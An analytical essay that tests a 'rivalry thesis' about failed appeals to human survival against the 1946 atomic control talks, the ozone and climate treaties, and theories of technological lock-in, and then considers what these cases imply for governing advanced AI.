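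The plan had a technical flaw. It relied on "denaturing", mixing nuclear fuel with another isotope so that a reactor could use it but a bomb could not. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this wouldn't work reliably. The report was also vague about what would happen to existing bombs.

The report is nevertheless the best evidence for Sears in the American part of the story. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever made, and senior officials published a plan for giving it up. The plan came out within weeks of a Soviet spy scandal, a crisis over Soviet troops in Iran and Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech. Realists can explain why its stages were cautious, but they have more trouble explaining why the plan existed at all. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the report's reception partly to growing fear of atomic war and partly to the scientists' campaign. Both would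 have raised leaders' estimates of q without changing the balance of power.

### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead", a very clear example of humanity securitization. His terms were more favourable to the United States than those of the report on which he based them. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and wanted to prevent the great powers from using their vetoes to protect themselves. He also left most mining and refining to private companies.

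Baruch's plan would have started with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium deposits and of its progress in atomic science. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would give up both, and the United States could then decide whether to go on. In the meantime, it would keep its bombs, factories, long-range bombers and overseas bases.

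Wallace had described the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman later modeled. American planners knew so little about the location of Soviet industry that they relied partly on captured German aerial photographs. With few atomic bombs, they needed to know which targets mattered most. A survey thorough enough to reassure Washington would have helped them choose. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have satisfied the Americans without looking to Stalin like a threat to his country's existence.

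Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. It would define violations as a crime against humanity but leave punishment to each country's courts. The veto would remain, and the United States would disarm before any strong system of control existed. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a cable to Washington, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, and said that inspection was the basic issue. He also worried that the Soviet Union would take the moral lead, and suggested winning it back by offering to discuss limits on all weapons.

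Both proposals used the language of human survival, and both would have left their sponsor better off than its rival. This is strong evidence for the realist view of framing. A defender of Sears might answer that the public speeches were for show, and that governments had already adopted the national narrative in private. That may be true, but if historians must look past what governments said to find the narrative that motivated them, "narrative" becomes hard to distinguish from "interest".

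Neither account fully explains the American position. Baruch spent much of his effort on abolishing the veto, though critics including Acheson pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it had one. Baruch wrote his own plan partly out of vanity, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier report.

### Ten votes to none

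The Soviet position softened in autumn 1946, at least on paper. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his government looked weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent control with special inspection bodies. The Wilson Center's history warns against taking this as a sign that either man wanted an agreement. Stalin's bomb programme continued throughout, and criticising the Baruch Plan while offering an alternative helped him limit any political advantage the Americans might gain from their monopoly.

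The commission approved its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that Gromyko had complained that the report didn't place the control system under the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet representative had taken no part in discussing the draft.

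In *1946*, a press report written that day, Kihss (1946) called the result "a historic agreement on major principles". But the commission's report needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. Wu (1972) reports in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the commission admitted in May 1948 that its talks had reached a stalemate, and that they ended in November 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test.

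Sears and a realist would both expect the two rivals to disagree, so the vote itself does little to separate the two accounts. Britain's conduct is more informative, because it voted for the report while restarting its own bomb project. Like the superpowers, Britain could support control in principle without slowing its work on the weapon.

### Where interests come from

Constructivists, who hold that states' interests and identities depend on shared ideas, object that realists treat the payoffs in the game as facts, when somebody has to decide that a bomb is worth 4 or that a particular state is a rival. Alexander Wendt, the best-known constructivist, observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones, a difference that the number of weapons doesn't explain.

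American officials in 1946, including Truman, often didn't know how many atomic bombs the country had. A war plan drawn up that January assumed 196, when there were about seven. Estimates of how long the monopoly would last also varied widely. Bush and Conant had spoken of four years, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the good uranium to catch up soon. Officials who accepted Groves's view had much more reason to keep the bomb than those who accepted Bush's. The material balance of power can't have settled American policy directly, because policymakers disagreed about what that balance was.

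Governments can also change their views on inspection. In the early 1980s both superpowers thought that letting the other inspect their missile factories would reveal too much. Within a few years Soviet leaders had concluded that their military was mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and American engineers had designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing much about others. The sensor was a technical advance, but the Soviet leaders had largely reassessed a risk they already knew about. That reassessment helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

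Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* goes further by treating nuclear deterrence as a securitization in its own right. On this view, the belief that a state needs the bomb to survive is a claim that governments persuaded people to accept, and a successful appeal for humanity would have to overcome it. This restores some of premise 2's importance, because the realist explanation becomes one of the two competing narratives. Lewis-Jones's argument applies better to the decades after 1946, when deterrence had become a settled doctrine, than to 1946 itself, when officials were still working out what the bomb was for.

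Realists can accept that beliefs matter and still doubt that arguments would have changed Stalin's. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Gromyko was right, Stalin's estimate of p was close to zero. In the game, once p falls below 0.1, even certainty of a catastrophe doesn't make restraint the better choice.

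But Roosevelt's decision to ignore Bohr may have helped to produce the distrust that Baruch later faced, because Soviet spies had told Stalin about the bomb project while his allies were hiding it from him. Zaidi and Dafoe mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, the Soviet Union might have accepted a junior role beside the United States, which could have made international control possible. Stalin's death would have changed the Soviet leadership without changing the balance of power.

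## Institutionalist explanations and the contrast between ozone and climate

Stalin had little reason to trust American promises in 1946 and no safe way to check them. Institutionalists, who study how treaties and international organisations affect what states do, see this kind of problem as a main obstacle to cooperation and think states can often fix it. In his 1984 book *After Hegemony*, Robert Keohane accepted the realist view that states are self-interested but argued that they can still cooperate if an agreement shows who is complying, makes bargaining easier, and ensures that states that cheat lose something later.

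Institutionalists argue that rivals will keep an agreement, even without trusting each other or putting humanity first, if compliance is visible, cheap and in each party's interest. If the rivalry thesis is right, the outcome should depend more on how hostile the great powers are. Comparing the two explanations requires the same states to face two similar problems in the same years, with different compliance costs. Ozone depletion and climate change come close, because both involve long-lived gases that many countries emit and that no country can control alone.

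### From spray cans to Montreal

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because it emerges unchanged each time. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

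Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American consumers soon more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments refused to follow, and Britain in particular protected Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers. The main quarrel over ozone was therefore between allies, with Europeans accusing Americans of scaremongering.

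Two changes broke the deadlock. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. The next year the American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, made progress on substitutes and supported international limits. CFCs weren't especially profitable, and a worldwide limit would create a market for replacements in which American companies had a lead. European officials suspected that the Americans had developed substitutes in secret.

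In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal for a 95 per cent cut and a European one for a freeze. The Montreal Protocol also let the Soviet Union count CFC factories it was already building, a small concession that helped bring in a rival. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

### Why countries joined and complied

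The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains that this removed the competitive advantage of staying out. Suppose a country makes $50 million a year from CFC products, $30 million of it from exports, and switching to substitutes would cost $20 million a year. Without a trade ban, it makes $50 million outside the treaty and $30 million inside, so it stays out. If all its customers have joined and stop buying, it makes only $20 million outside, so it joins. If customers for only half its exports have joined, it still makes $35 million outside, so it stays out. A trade ban therefore needs enough initial members to draw others in, and each new member then makes staying out more expensive for the rest.

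Poorer countries needed a different incentive. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund helped them pay for substitutes. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that rich states could afford these payments because substitutes made the benefits of a ban so large compared with its cost. When Russia missed its deadline in the 1990s, the United States and other donors helped pay to close its CFC factories.

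The OECD lists the procedure for tightening controls among the Montreal Protocol's main innovations. A two-thirds vote can speed up an existing phase-out for every member, and no great power has a veto, though in practice the parties decide by consensus. In the 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy, governments argued for months over the veto.

Cheating has also been fairly easy to detect. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite research that found a rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, from China. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China using air samples from South Korea and Japan, and emissions fell again after the findings became public. No inspector had to enter a Chinese factory to find the problem, so this is close to the ideal case in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, in which monitoring reveals cheating and nothing else.

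The ozone layer is recovering slowly, and weather can hide the trend in any one year. According to a World Meteorological Organization bulletin (WMO 2026), the 2025 Antarctic hole was among the smallest in decades. At its worst, 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. The American ocean and atmosphere agency (NOAA 2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects recovery later this century. One of the agency's scientific partners estimates that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that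 the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

### Would the United States have acted alone?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in the late 1980s what the treaty would cost and save the United States. Sunstein takes the figures, in billions of 1985 dollars, from a 2005 book by the economist Scott Barrett.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
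|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | None | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | None | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if every other country had done nothing. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, because the benefits to Americans' health alone made cutting CFCs the better choice for the United States whatever other countries did.

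The ozone figures in the table show why that concern would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer. By 2100, American action alone would have left almost as much ozone loss as having no controls, because other countries' emissions were growing. Most of the benefit of acting alone must have come from delaying the damage. National interest can explain why the United States wanted a treaty, but the trade ban and the fund made it attractive to many other countries.

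The estimates are rough. The EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165, while figures based on a 1997 Canadian study suggest the treaty would prevent about 333,500 deaths worldwide by 2060. The gap is large even allowing for the EPA's much longer period. But the conclusion would hold even if the benefit of acting alone were a tenth of the EPA's estimate, because that would still be more than six times the cost.

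The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* makes a better objection, that nationwide costs and benefits are of limited value in predicting political action. Ozone loss exposed people in Britain to skin damage too, yet the British government resisted limits while the country's main producer exported CFCs. The United States also banned CFC sprays almost a decade before the EPA made these estimates. Sunstein can reply that a cost-benefit study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration. National costs and benefits and industry interests probably both mattered, since the low cost that impressed the economists also weakened industry's opposition.

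### A larger threat and a weaker treaty

Climate change had at least as strong a claim to be a threat to everyone. *Second Only to Nuclear War*, a study of how scientists presented the problem, describes a 1988 Toronto conference where they depicted climate change as a security threat. They raised the possibility of human extinction, using themes from the debates over nuclear winter and the ozone hole. Later that year, the UN General Assembly called climate change a "common concern of mankind".

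The treaty that followed, the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, set no numerical limits on emissions, largely because the United States opposed them. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required rich countries as a group to cut emissions to about 5 per cent below their 1990 level by 2008–2012, but it set no targets for developing countries and included no trade penalties. Months before the protocol was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

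Sunstein again compares costs and benefits, using work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Their central estimate was that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits, in 1990 dollars. If the United States acted alone, it would pay the same and gain roughly nothing. They expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

These figures are even less certain than the ozone ones. The estimated cost ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emissions permits. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, was more optimistic. He found that worldwide benefits should exceed costs if countries made the cuts cheaply, though he doubted that they would make the cuts at all. But even if a treaty benefits the world as a whole, the country whose participation matters most may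 still expect to lose from it.

Climate change offered a worse bargain than ozone for several reasons. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, stresses that far more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion and that the response has to be much broader. Replacing CFCs meant redesigning some products, whereas fossil fuels power transport, heating, farming and most industry. Rich countries feared skin cancer and could pay poorer ones to avoid CFCs, but Legal Planet points out that the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and can't pay wealthy emitters to stop. Governments also can't easily copy the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, because almost everything they trade involves carbon emissions.

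*Breaking the Impasse* (Farrell, 2014) reports that by 2010 global carbon dioxide emissions were 45 per cent above their 1990 level. The 2015 Paris Agreement gained much wider participation than Kyoto by letting each government choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it. Aldy and Barrett had earlier found that most proposals for replacing Kyoto dealt inadequately with incentives to join and comply, and Paris has much the same weakness. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

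### The test for the rivalry thesis

Governments protected the ozone layer during the Cold War and failed on climate in calmer years. This timing, like that of Sears's other episodes, counts against rivalry as the main obstacle. Even countries with no reason to fear one another struggled with Kyoto. Canada had promised to cut its emissions by 6 per cent, but by 2003 they had risen by 24 per cent, and it later withdrew. Spain had agreed to limit its increase to 15 per cent but had reached 42 per cent. The European Union eventually met its joint target, so Kyoto wasn't a complete failure, but great-power rivalry doesn't explain why its members found compliance hard.

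Rivalry may explain more of the recent climate deadlock than of the failures of the 1990s. China is now both the largest emitter and America's main competitor, but in 1997 its economy was about a ninth the size of America's. Sears's supporters might point out that the Senate complained of "trade disadvantages" in its resolution and that Bush objected to China's exemption. That sounds like a concern with relative gains, but Bush also objected to India's exemption.

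The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol is a better test, because it deals with climate change and involves the same two rivals. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. The amendment commits rich countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by the mid-2030s and gives developing countries longer. China joined in 2021. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks with the United States over a dispute about Taiwan, but the US Senate approved the amendment the following month by a large bipartisan majority.

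*Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (Rabe, 2026) attributes much of this support to the same features that helped in 1987. Companies had alternatives to sell, and countries that failed to comply risked losing access to markets. Rabe reports that 163 nations and the European Union have ratified the amendment. This strongly supports the institutionalists, because the costs differed from those in the wider climate talks while the framing and the rivalry were much the same.

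Kigali is under threat, however, mainly from a change in American domestic policy. Congress has stopped American payments to the Multilateral Fund, which had received about a quarter of its revenue from them, and Rabe expects the EPA to delay some domestic rules. He thinks the damage will be significant but not fatal. Neither great-power rivalry nor the treaty's design explains this change in policy well.

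Institutionalism can become circular too. If a government joins a treaty, a scholar can always say that joining must have been in its interest. In these two cases, though, analysts estimated the costs while governments were still deciding, so the explanation doesn't depend only on hindsight. In a 2024 Project Syndicate article, Scott Barrett and others conclude that governments should make narrower, binding climate agreements on the Montreal model.

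### A cheap sacrifice

The best defence of Sears is that protecting the ozone layer required very little sacrifice. The EPA estimated the total cost at $21 billion, less than one month of American defence spending in 1987. No government had to give up a weapon it relied on or let a rival overtake it. Success under those conditions is weak evidence of how governments would treat technologies with military value.

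Some ozone-depleting chemicals had military uses. Halons put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and the 1987 treaty only froze their production while it cut CFCs by half. But rich countries ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production, which weakens any support the 1987 terms might seem to give Sears. Armed forces could keep using recycled stocks, so the ban affected them little.

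The defence is sound, but it also removes evidence for the rivalry thesis. If ozone is a poor test because CFCs had little military value, then so is biodiversity, and probably climate change. The United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol even though its targets excluded emissions from multilateral military operations, which weakens the reply that fossil fuels are strategic because they power armies and industry. Without the environmental cases, Sears's list has only two failures, the control of atomic energy and the prohibition of nuclear weapons. That makes the thesis mainly about weapons, and whether it applies to AI depends on how closely AI resembles a weapon.

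### Where AI falls

The table compares the three problems on the factors that mattered most for ozone and climate. The entries for AI are judgments about the most capable systems.

| Factor | Ozone | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few large chemical companies | Nearly every business and household | A few companies, mainly in the United States and China |
| Substitutes | Available at low cost | Improving, but costly to adopt in the 1990s | Only for some uses |
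| Visibility | High, through air sampling | Fairly high for national emissions | High for large data centres, low for what they run |
| Benefit from defecting | Small commercial gain | Cheaper energy | Possibly a large commercial and military lead |

AI's most favourable factor is its small number of producers. Few companies can train the most capable systems, and they depend on advanced chips that even fewer can make. But this advantage may not last, because training a system of a given ability tends to get cheaper, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it.

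Substitutes are harder to find for dangerous AI than for CFCs. Refrigerator buyers don't care which gas is inside as long as the food stays cold, but a company buying AI often wants the general ability that makes the system dangerous. Specialised systems can do some jobs, such as predicting protein shapes, but they can't replace a general one. DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it had other chemicals to sell, while AI companies that ask for limits are offering to restrict their main product.

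Cheating would also be harder to detect. A satellite can spot a large data centre, but there is no equivalent of measuring chlorine in the air to show whether the centre is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Finding out could require the intrusive inspections that make arms control difficult. Governments might also gain far more from a secret lead in AI than from a secret CFC factory.

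Trade restrictions might change that calculation, as they did for ozone. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban stopped applying to a country once it accepted the rules, whereas the United States introduced its 2022 controls on advanced chips to slow China down. An arrangement for AI comparable to Montreal's would have to offer China access to chips in return for limits that the United States also accepted.

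Whether a country would gain by restraining AI on its own depends on where the danger comes from. If the main risk is that a developer loses control of its own system, restraint protects a country at least from its own mistakes. If a system built anywhere could harm everyone, restraint by one country may only delay the harm, as American CFC cuts would have done without the treaty.

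## Explanations from uncertainty, habit and distant harm

Explanations based on rivalry, military value or treaty design mostly assume that leaders know roughly how large a danger is and weigh it when they decide. Some scholars doubt this, arguing that leaders may recognise a danger too late, leave it to their successors or get so used to it that they stop seeing it as an emergency. American officials had estimates of what ozone loss would cost before they signed the Montreal Protocol. Nobody could have given President Truman anything similar for nuclear weapons in 1945, when the United States had used two of them and no other country could make one.

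### A danger recognised too late

Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, builds on Sears's work in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He asks why states adopt a technology that could destroy civilisation and then cannot give it up. Part of the answer is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes its first half: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that change is slow and expensive.

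In 1946, leaders had some reason to doubt that the atomic bomb threatened all humanity. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and the American stockpile was still tiny. The case that nuclear weapons threatened everyone grew much stronger in 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and again in 1983, with the first detailed studies of nuclear winter. But by 1960 the United States had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons, and by 1983 the world had about 60,000. Western Europe relied on these weapons for protection against larger Soviet armies, and laboratories, air bases and military careers depended on them.

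Governments sometimes give up entrenched technologies. Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme after 26 years, and governments agreed to phase out CFCs when the world's refrigerators ran on them. In both cases, something else could do the same job. Lock-in therefore matters most when a technology has no good substitute, and most nuclear powers think nothing else deters an attack as well as nuclear weapons.

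The dilemma also explains the decisions of the 1940s less well than what came later. Bohr, Bush and Conant had all predicted an arms race before Hiroshima, and leaders discounted their warnings partly because they distrusted the Soviet Union. Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless, and favoured policies that governments could adjust as evidence came in. In 1946 that might have meant keeping the number of bombs small while scientists learned more about their effects. But the United States would have had to trust the Soviet Union to do the same, so rivalry would still have been an obstacle.

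### Small risks that add up

Rendall also argues that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but far more destructive. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) notes that wars between great powers averaged about two a century in the modern era and that none has happened since 1945. Rare disasters get less attention than they deserve, a problem the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the "tragedy of the uncommons".

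A small yearly risk can become a large one over time. If the chance of nuclear war is p in any year, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent as an illustration. Rendall says only that the true figure is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million.

| Period | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|
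| Eight-year presidency | 4% |
| Forty years | 18% |
| One century | 39% |
| Two centuries | 63% |

A president who serves eight years therefore has a 96 per cent chance of leaving office without a nuclear war. Halving the yearly risk would raise that to 98 per cent, but voters would almost certainly see no difference, while any political damage would be immediate. Rendall also points out that leaders look to other governments for cues, and conclude that the situation must be tolerable if nobody else is alarmed.

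The calculation depends heavily on the yearly risk staying the same. In their Russian article *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (2022), Yevgeny Uchaev and Artem Kvartalnov discuss an objection by the political scientist Joseph Nye. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a fifth every year, the total risk over all future time is only about 5 per cent. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find neither assumption realistic, because the risk has risen and fallen, with peaks in 1962, 1983 and 2022. Rendall claims only that catastrophe is nearly certain if nothing changes, and accepts that political change or new technology could make nuclear weapons harmless.

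If a nuclear war probably lies far in the future, later generations will suffer most of the harm. Rendall argued in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* that deterrence gives people now alive "a better chance of dying in bed" and leaves the survivors of an eventual war to deal with the aftermath. The supposed benefit, fewer conventional wars, comes immediately. From a selfish point of view, deterrence might even be a good bet for citizens of a nuclear state, and it might remain one for each new generation until the war came.

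The table suggests a limit to this argument. At 0.5 per cent a year, someone with forty years to live has an 18 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war, so people alive today bear much of the danger themselves. At 0.05 per cent a year, the chance is only 2 per cent over forty years but 39 per cent over a thousand, so a larger share of the risk falls on people not yet born, who have no say in the matter.

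### What surveys show

Most people don't seem to be making this selfish calculation, and Rendall doesn't claim they are. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent. That is about 1.7 per cent a year over forty years, though some respondents were probably thinking of terrorism. In Russian polls in 2015, 2016 and 2018, 75 to 80 per cent of respondents said a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would lead to human extinction.

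But few people make the danger of nuclear war a political priority. In mid-2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin. In the 1980s, 44 per cent of students in a University of New Hampshire study thought there was at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000. More than half were involved in some social or political cause, but only 12 per cent were involved in one related to the arms race.

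Howard Schuman and colleagues asked Americans at about the same time why they hadn't chosen nuclear war as the country's most important problem. The most common explanation was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment, inflation and budget cuts mattered now. Others said they could do nothing about it. These answers are better evidence of procrastination than of people knowingly passing the harm to their descendants.

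Polls can also prompt the worry they measure. Rendall cites a survey in which 80 per cent of Europeans at least partly agreed that the prospect of nuclear war frightened them, though 39 per cent at least partly agreed that they had never seriously worried about it.

Some of the poll results suggest that the sense of helplessness Rendall uses to explain public neglect comes partly from distrust of a rival. Americans and Russians tend to say that disarmament by every country would be desirable but isn't feasible, largely because they expect other countries to block it. Russians have seen the United States as the main source of nuclear danger since at least the late 1990s. Americans who see a greater threat of attack are more likely to want to keep nuclear weapons.

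### States that expect to last indefinitely

Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that the main obstacle is the system of sovereign states and its assumptions about time. Governments generally act as though their states will last indefinitely. A warning that humanity's time may run out conflicts with that assumption and implies that states may have to give up some of their independence to survive. Officials therefore tend to "eternalize" the danger, reinterpreting it as something humanity can live with forever.

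Their 2022 article describes several ways of doing this with nuclear weapons. One is to deny that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, as the American strategist Herman Kahn did when he argued that a country could fight one and recover. Another is to expect a technical solution, such as Reagan's missile shield. A third is religious. Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that if an aggressor attacked Russia with nuclear weapons, Russians would go to heaven as martyrs. Uchaev and Kvartalnov read the remark as giving meaning to retaliation that would no longer serve any practical purpose.

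People who took the possible end of humanity most seriously often challenged sovereignty. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". ICAN, by contrast, stresses the illegality of nuclear weapons and the suffering they would cause. The treaty it campaigned for gives no international body the power to force a state to comply.

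The historical argument behind this theory is less secure. Uchaev and Kvartalnov note that medieval Christian rulers used the expected end of the world to justify universal empires, while early modern France and England banned apocalyptic prophecies. But they concede that ancient Egypt, China and pre-Christian Rome had empires without expecting time to end, so beliefs about time don't determine how people organise politics.

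In 2024 Uchaev and Kvartalnov applied the theory to the talks on atomic energy in the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992. The climate case is useful because US–Soviet rivalry was fading by then, so the failure needs some other explanation. But the same sovereign states had just agreed to protect the ozone layer, and a cause that is always present can't explain why some attempts succeed and others fail. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could reply that states may ban a gas or a weapon they can do without but won't submit to a higher authority, and that the theory explains this limit. The treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, fits that reply.

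The term "eternalize" is also very broad. If it covers denial, faith in technology and faith in heaven, it is hard to think of an official policy, short of supporting something like a world government, that would count against the theory.

### Deterrence as a source of identity

Lewis-Jones starts from ontological security, the stable sense of identity that Vuori says China seeks through its official language. The argument draws on the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, who holds that a state can get this stability from a routine that makes it physically less safe. During the Cold War, the United States defined itself partly by its opposition to the Soviet Union, and preparing for nuclear war became part of that routine. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won, but both countries kept relying on deterrence. NATO says it will remain a nuclear alliance as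 long as nuclear weapons exist.

Lewis-Jones concludes that survival can't be the real motive for deterrence, because deterrence puts survival at risk. That doesn't follow, because a government may think giving up nuclear weapons is more dangerous than keeping them, just as a patient may accept a dangerous operation because the disease is more dangerous. Rendall cites a British study from the 1980s which found that many people thought nuclear war probable in the long run but still considered deterrence the best available way to keep the peace for as long as possible.

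Decisions in which military danger was not the main concern are better evidence for Lewis-Jones. In October 1946 some British ministers thought an atomic programme would cost too much. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted on a British bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". He had just had an uncomfortable conversation with his American counterpart, James Byrnes, and didn't want a successor to be spoken to in the same way. Bevin was worried about Britain's standing with an ally, so a desire for status can support a weapons programme even without a rival.

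Lewis-Jones wants the nuclear powers to adopt "common security", in which adversaries seek safety together rather than against one another. The idea goes back to a 1982 international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. It would replace states' old routine with a new one, and Lewis-Jones thinks it would also suit liberal states better, because threatening to kill millions of civilians is hard to reconcile with a commitment to human rights.

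### If rivalry ended tomorrow

If the rivalry thesis is right, the United States, Russia and China would remove the main obstacle to an agreement on abolishing nuclear weapons by settling all their disputes.

Rendall's argument suggests that the three states would make some cuts to their nuclear arsenals and put off the rest, because the yearly risk would look smaller than ever and their defences would still depend on nuclear weapons. If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, the three states would keep treating the remaining weapons as permanent, since friendly states are still sovereign. Lewis-Jones's argument implies that they would look for a new enemy or another reason to keep the weapons, unless common security gave them a different source of stability.

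The end of the Cold War nearly tested the thesis. The United States and Russia dismantled most of their warheads, which is good evidence that rivalry had been keeping the numbers high. But they kept thousands, and Britain and France also remained nuclear powers. In *Structure amid change*, Budjeryn (2026) asks why the collapse of a nuclear superpower changed the international order so little. Russia became the Soviet Union's only nuclear successor, kept nuclear parity with the United States and took over the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council.

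Sears's supporters could say that the rivalry never really ended. Rendall blames Western governments for putting more effort into winning the Cold War than into securing the peace afterwards, and mentions the expansion of NATO and the wars in Kosovo and Iraq. Lewis-Jones adds that Western governments continued to define their security against Russia. If that is true, deterrence helped sustain the rivalry, and the causation runs partly in the opposite direction from the one Sears described.

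South Africa is a clearer case, because its government gave up its nuclear weapons completely. It had secretly built six and dismantled them around 1990, as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended. This fits the rivalry thesis well, although the approaching end of white minority rule also mattered. The programme was small and few people depended on it, so Rendall's argument about lock-in gives little reason to expect resistance.

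Rendall's account is best understood as a supplement to the rivalry thesis. Rivalry helps explain why states built nuclear weapons, while lock-in and procrastination help explain why they kept them when relations improved. Lewis-Jones's account is also a supplement, since the identity it describes usually depends on having an enemy. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's theory is closer to a replacement, in which rivalry is one symptom of a world divided into sovereign states. But their theory explains the least about why some attempts succeed.

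### Could AI become locked in too?

Rendall expects the same pattern with climate engineering and, more tentatively, with AI. Governments might spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, then feel free to keep burning fossil fuels. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures could soar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "state risk", one that accumulates as long as people remain in a dangerous condition.

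Many researchers see superintelligent AI as a "transition risk", which people face once and leave behind if they align the system with human aims. Rendall doubts it would be so simple, because alignment may be a long and messy job, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a solution might not last. He borrows an image from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung multiplies their money by five, but the top one kills everyone. Since nobody knows which rung is the top, the next step can always look worth taking.

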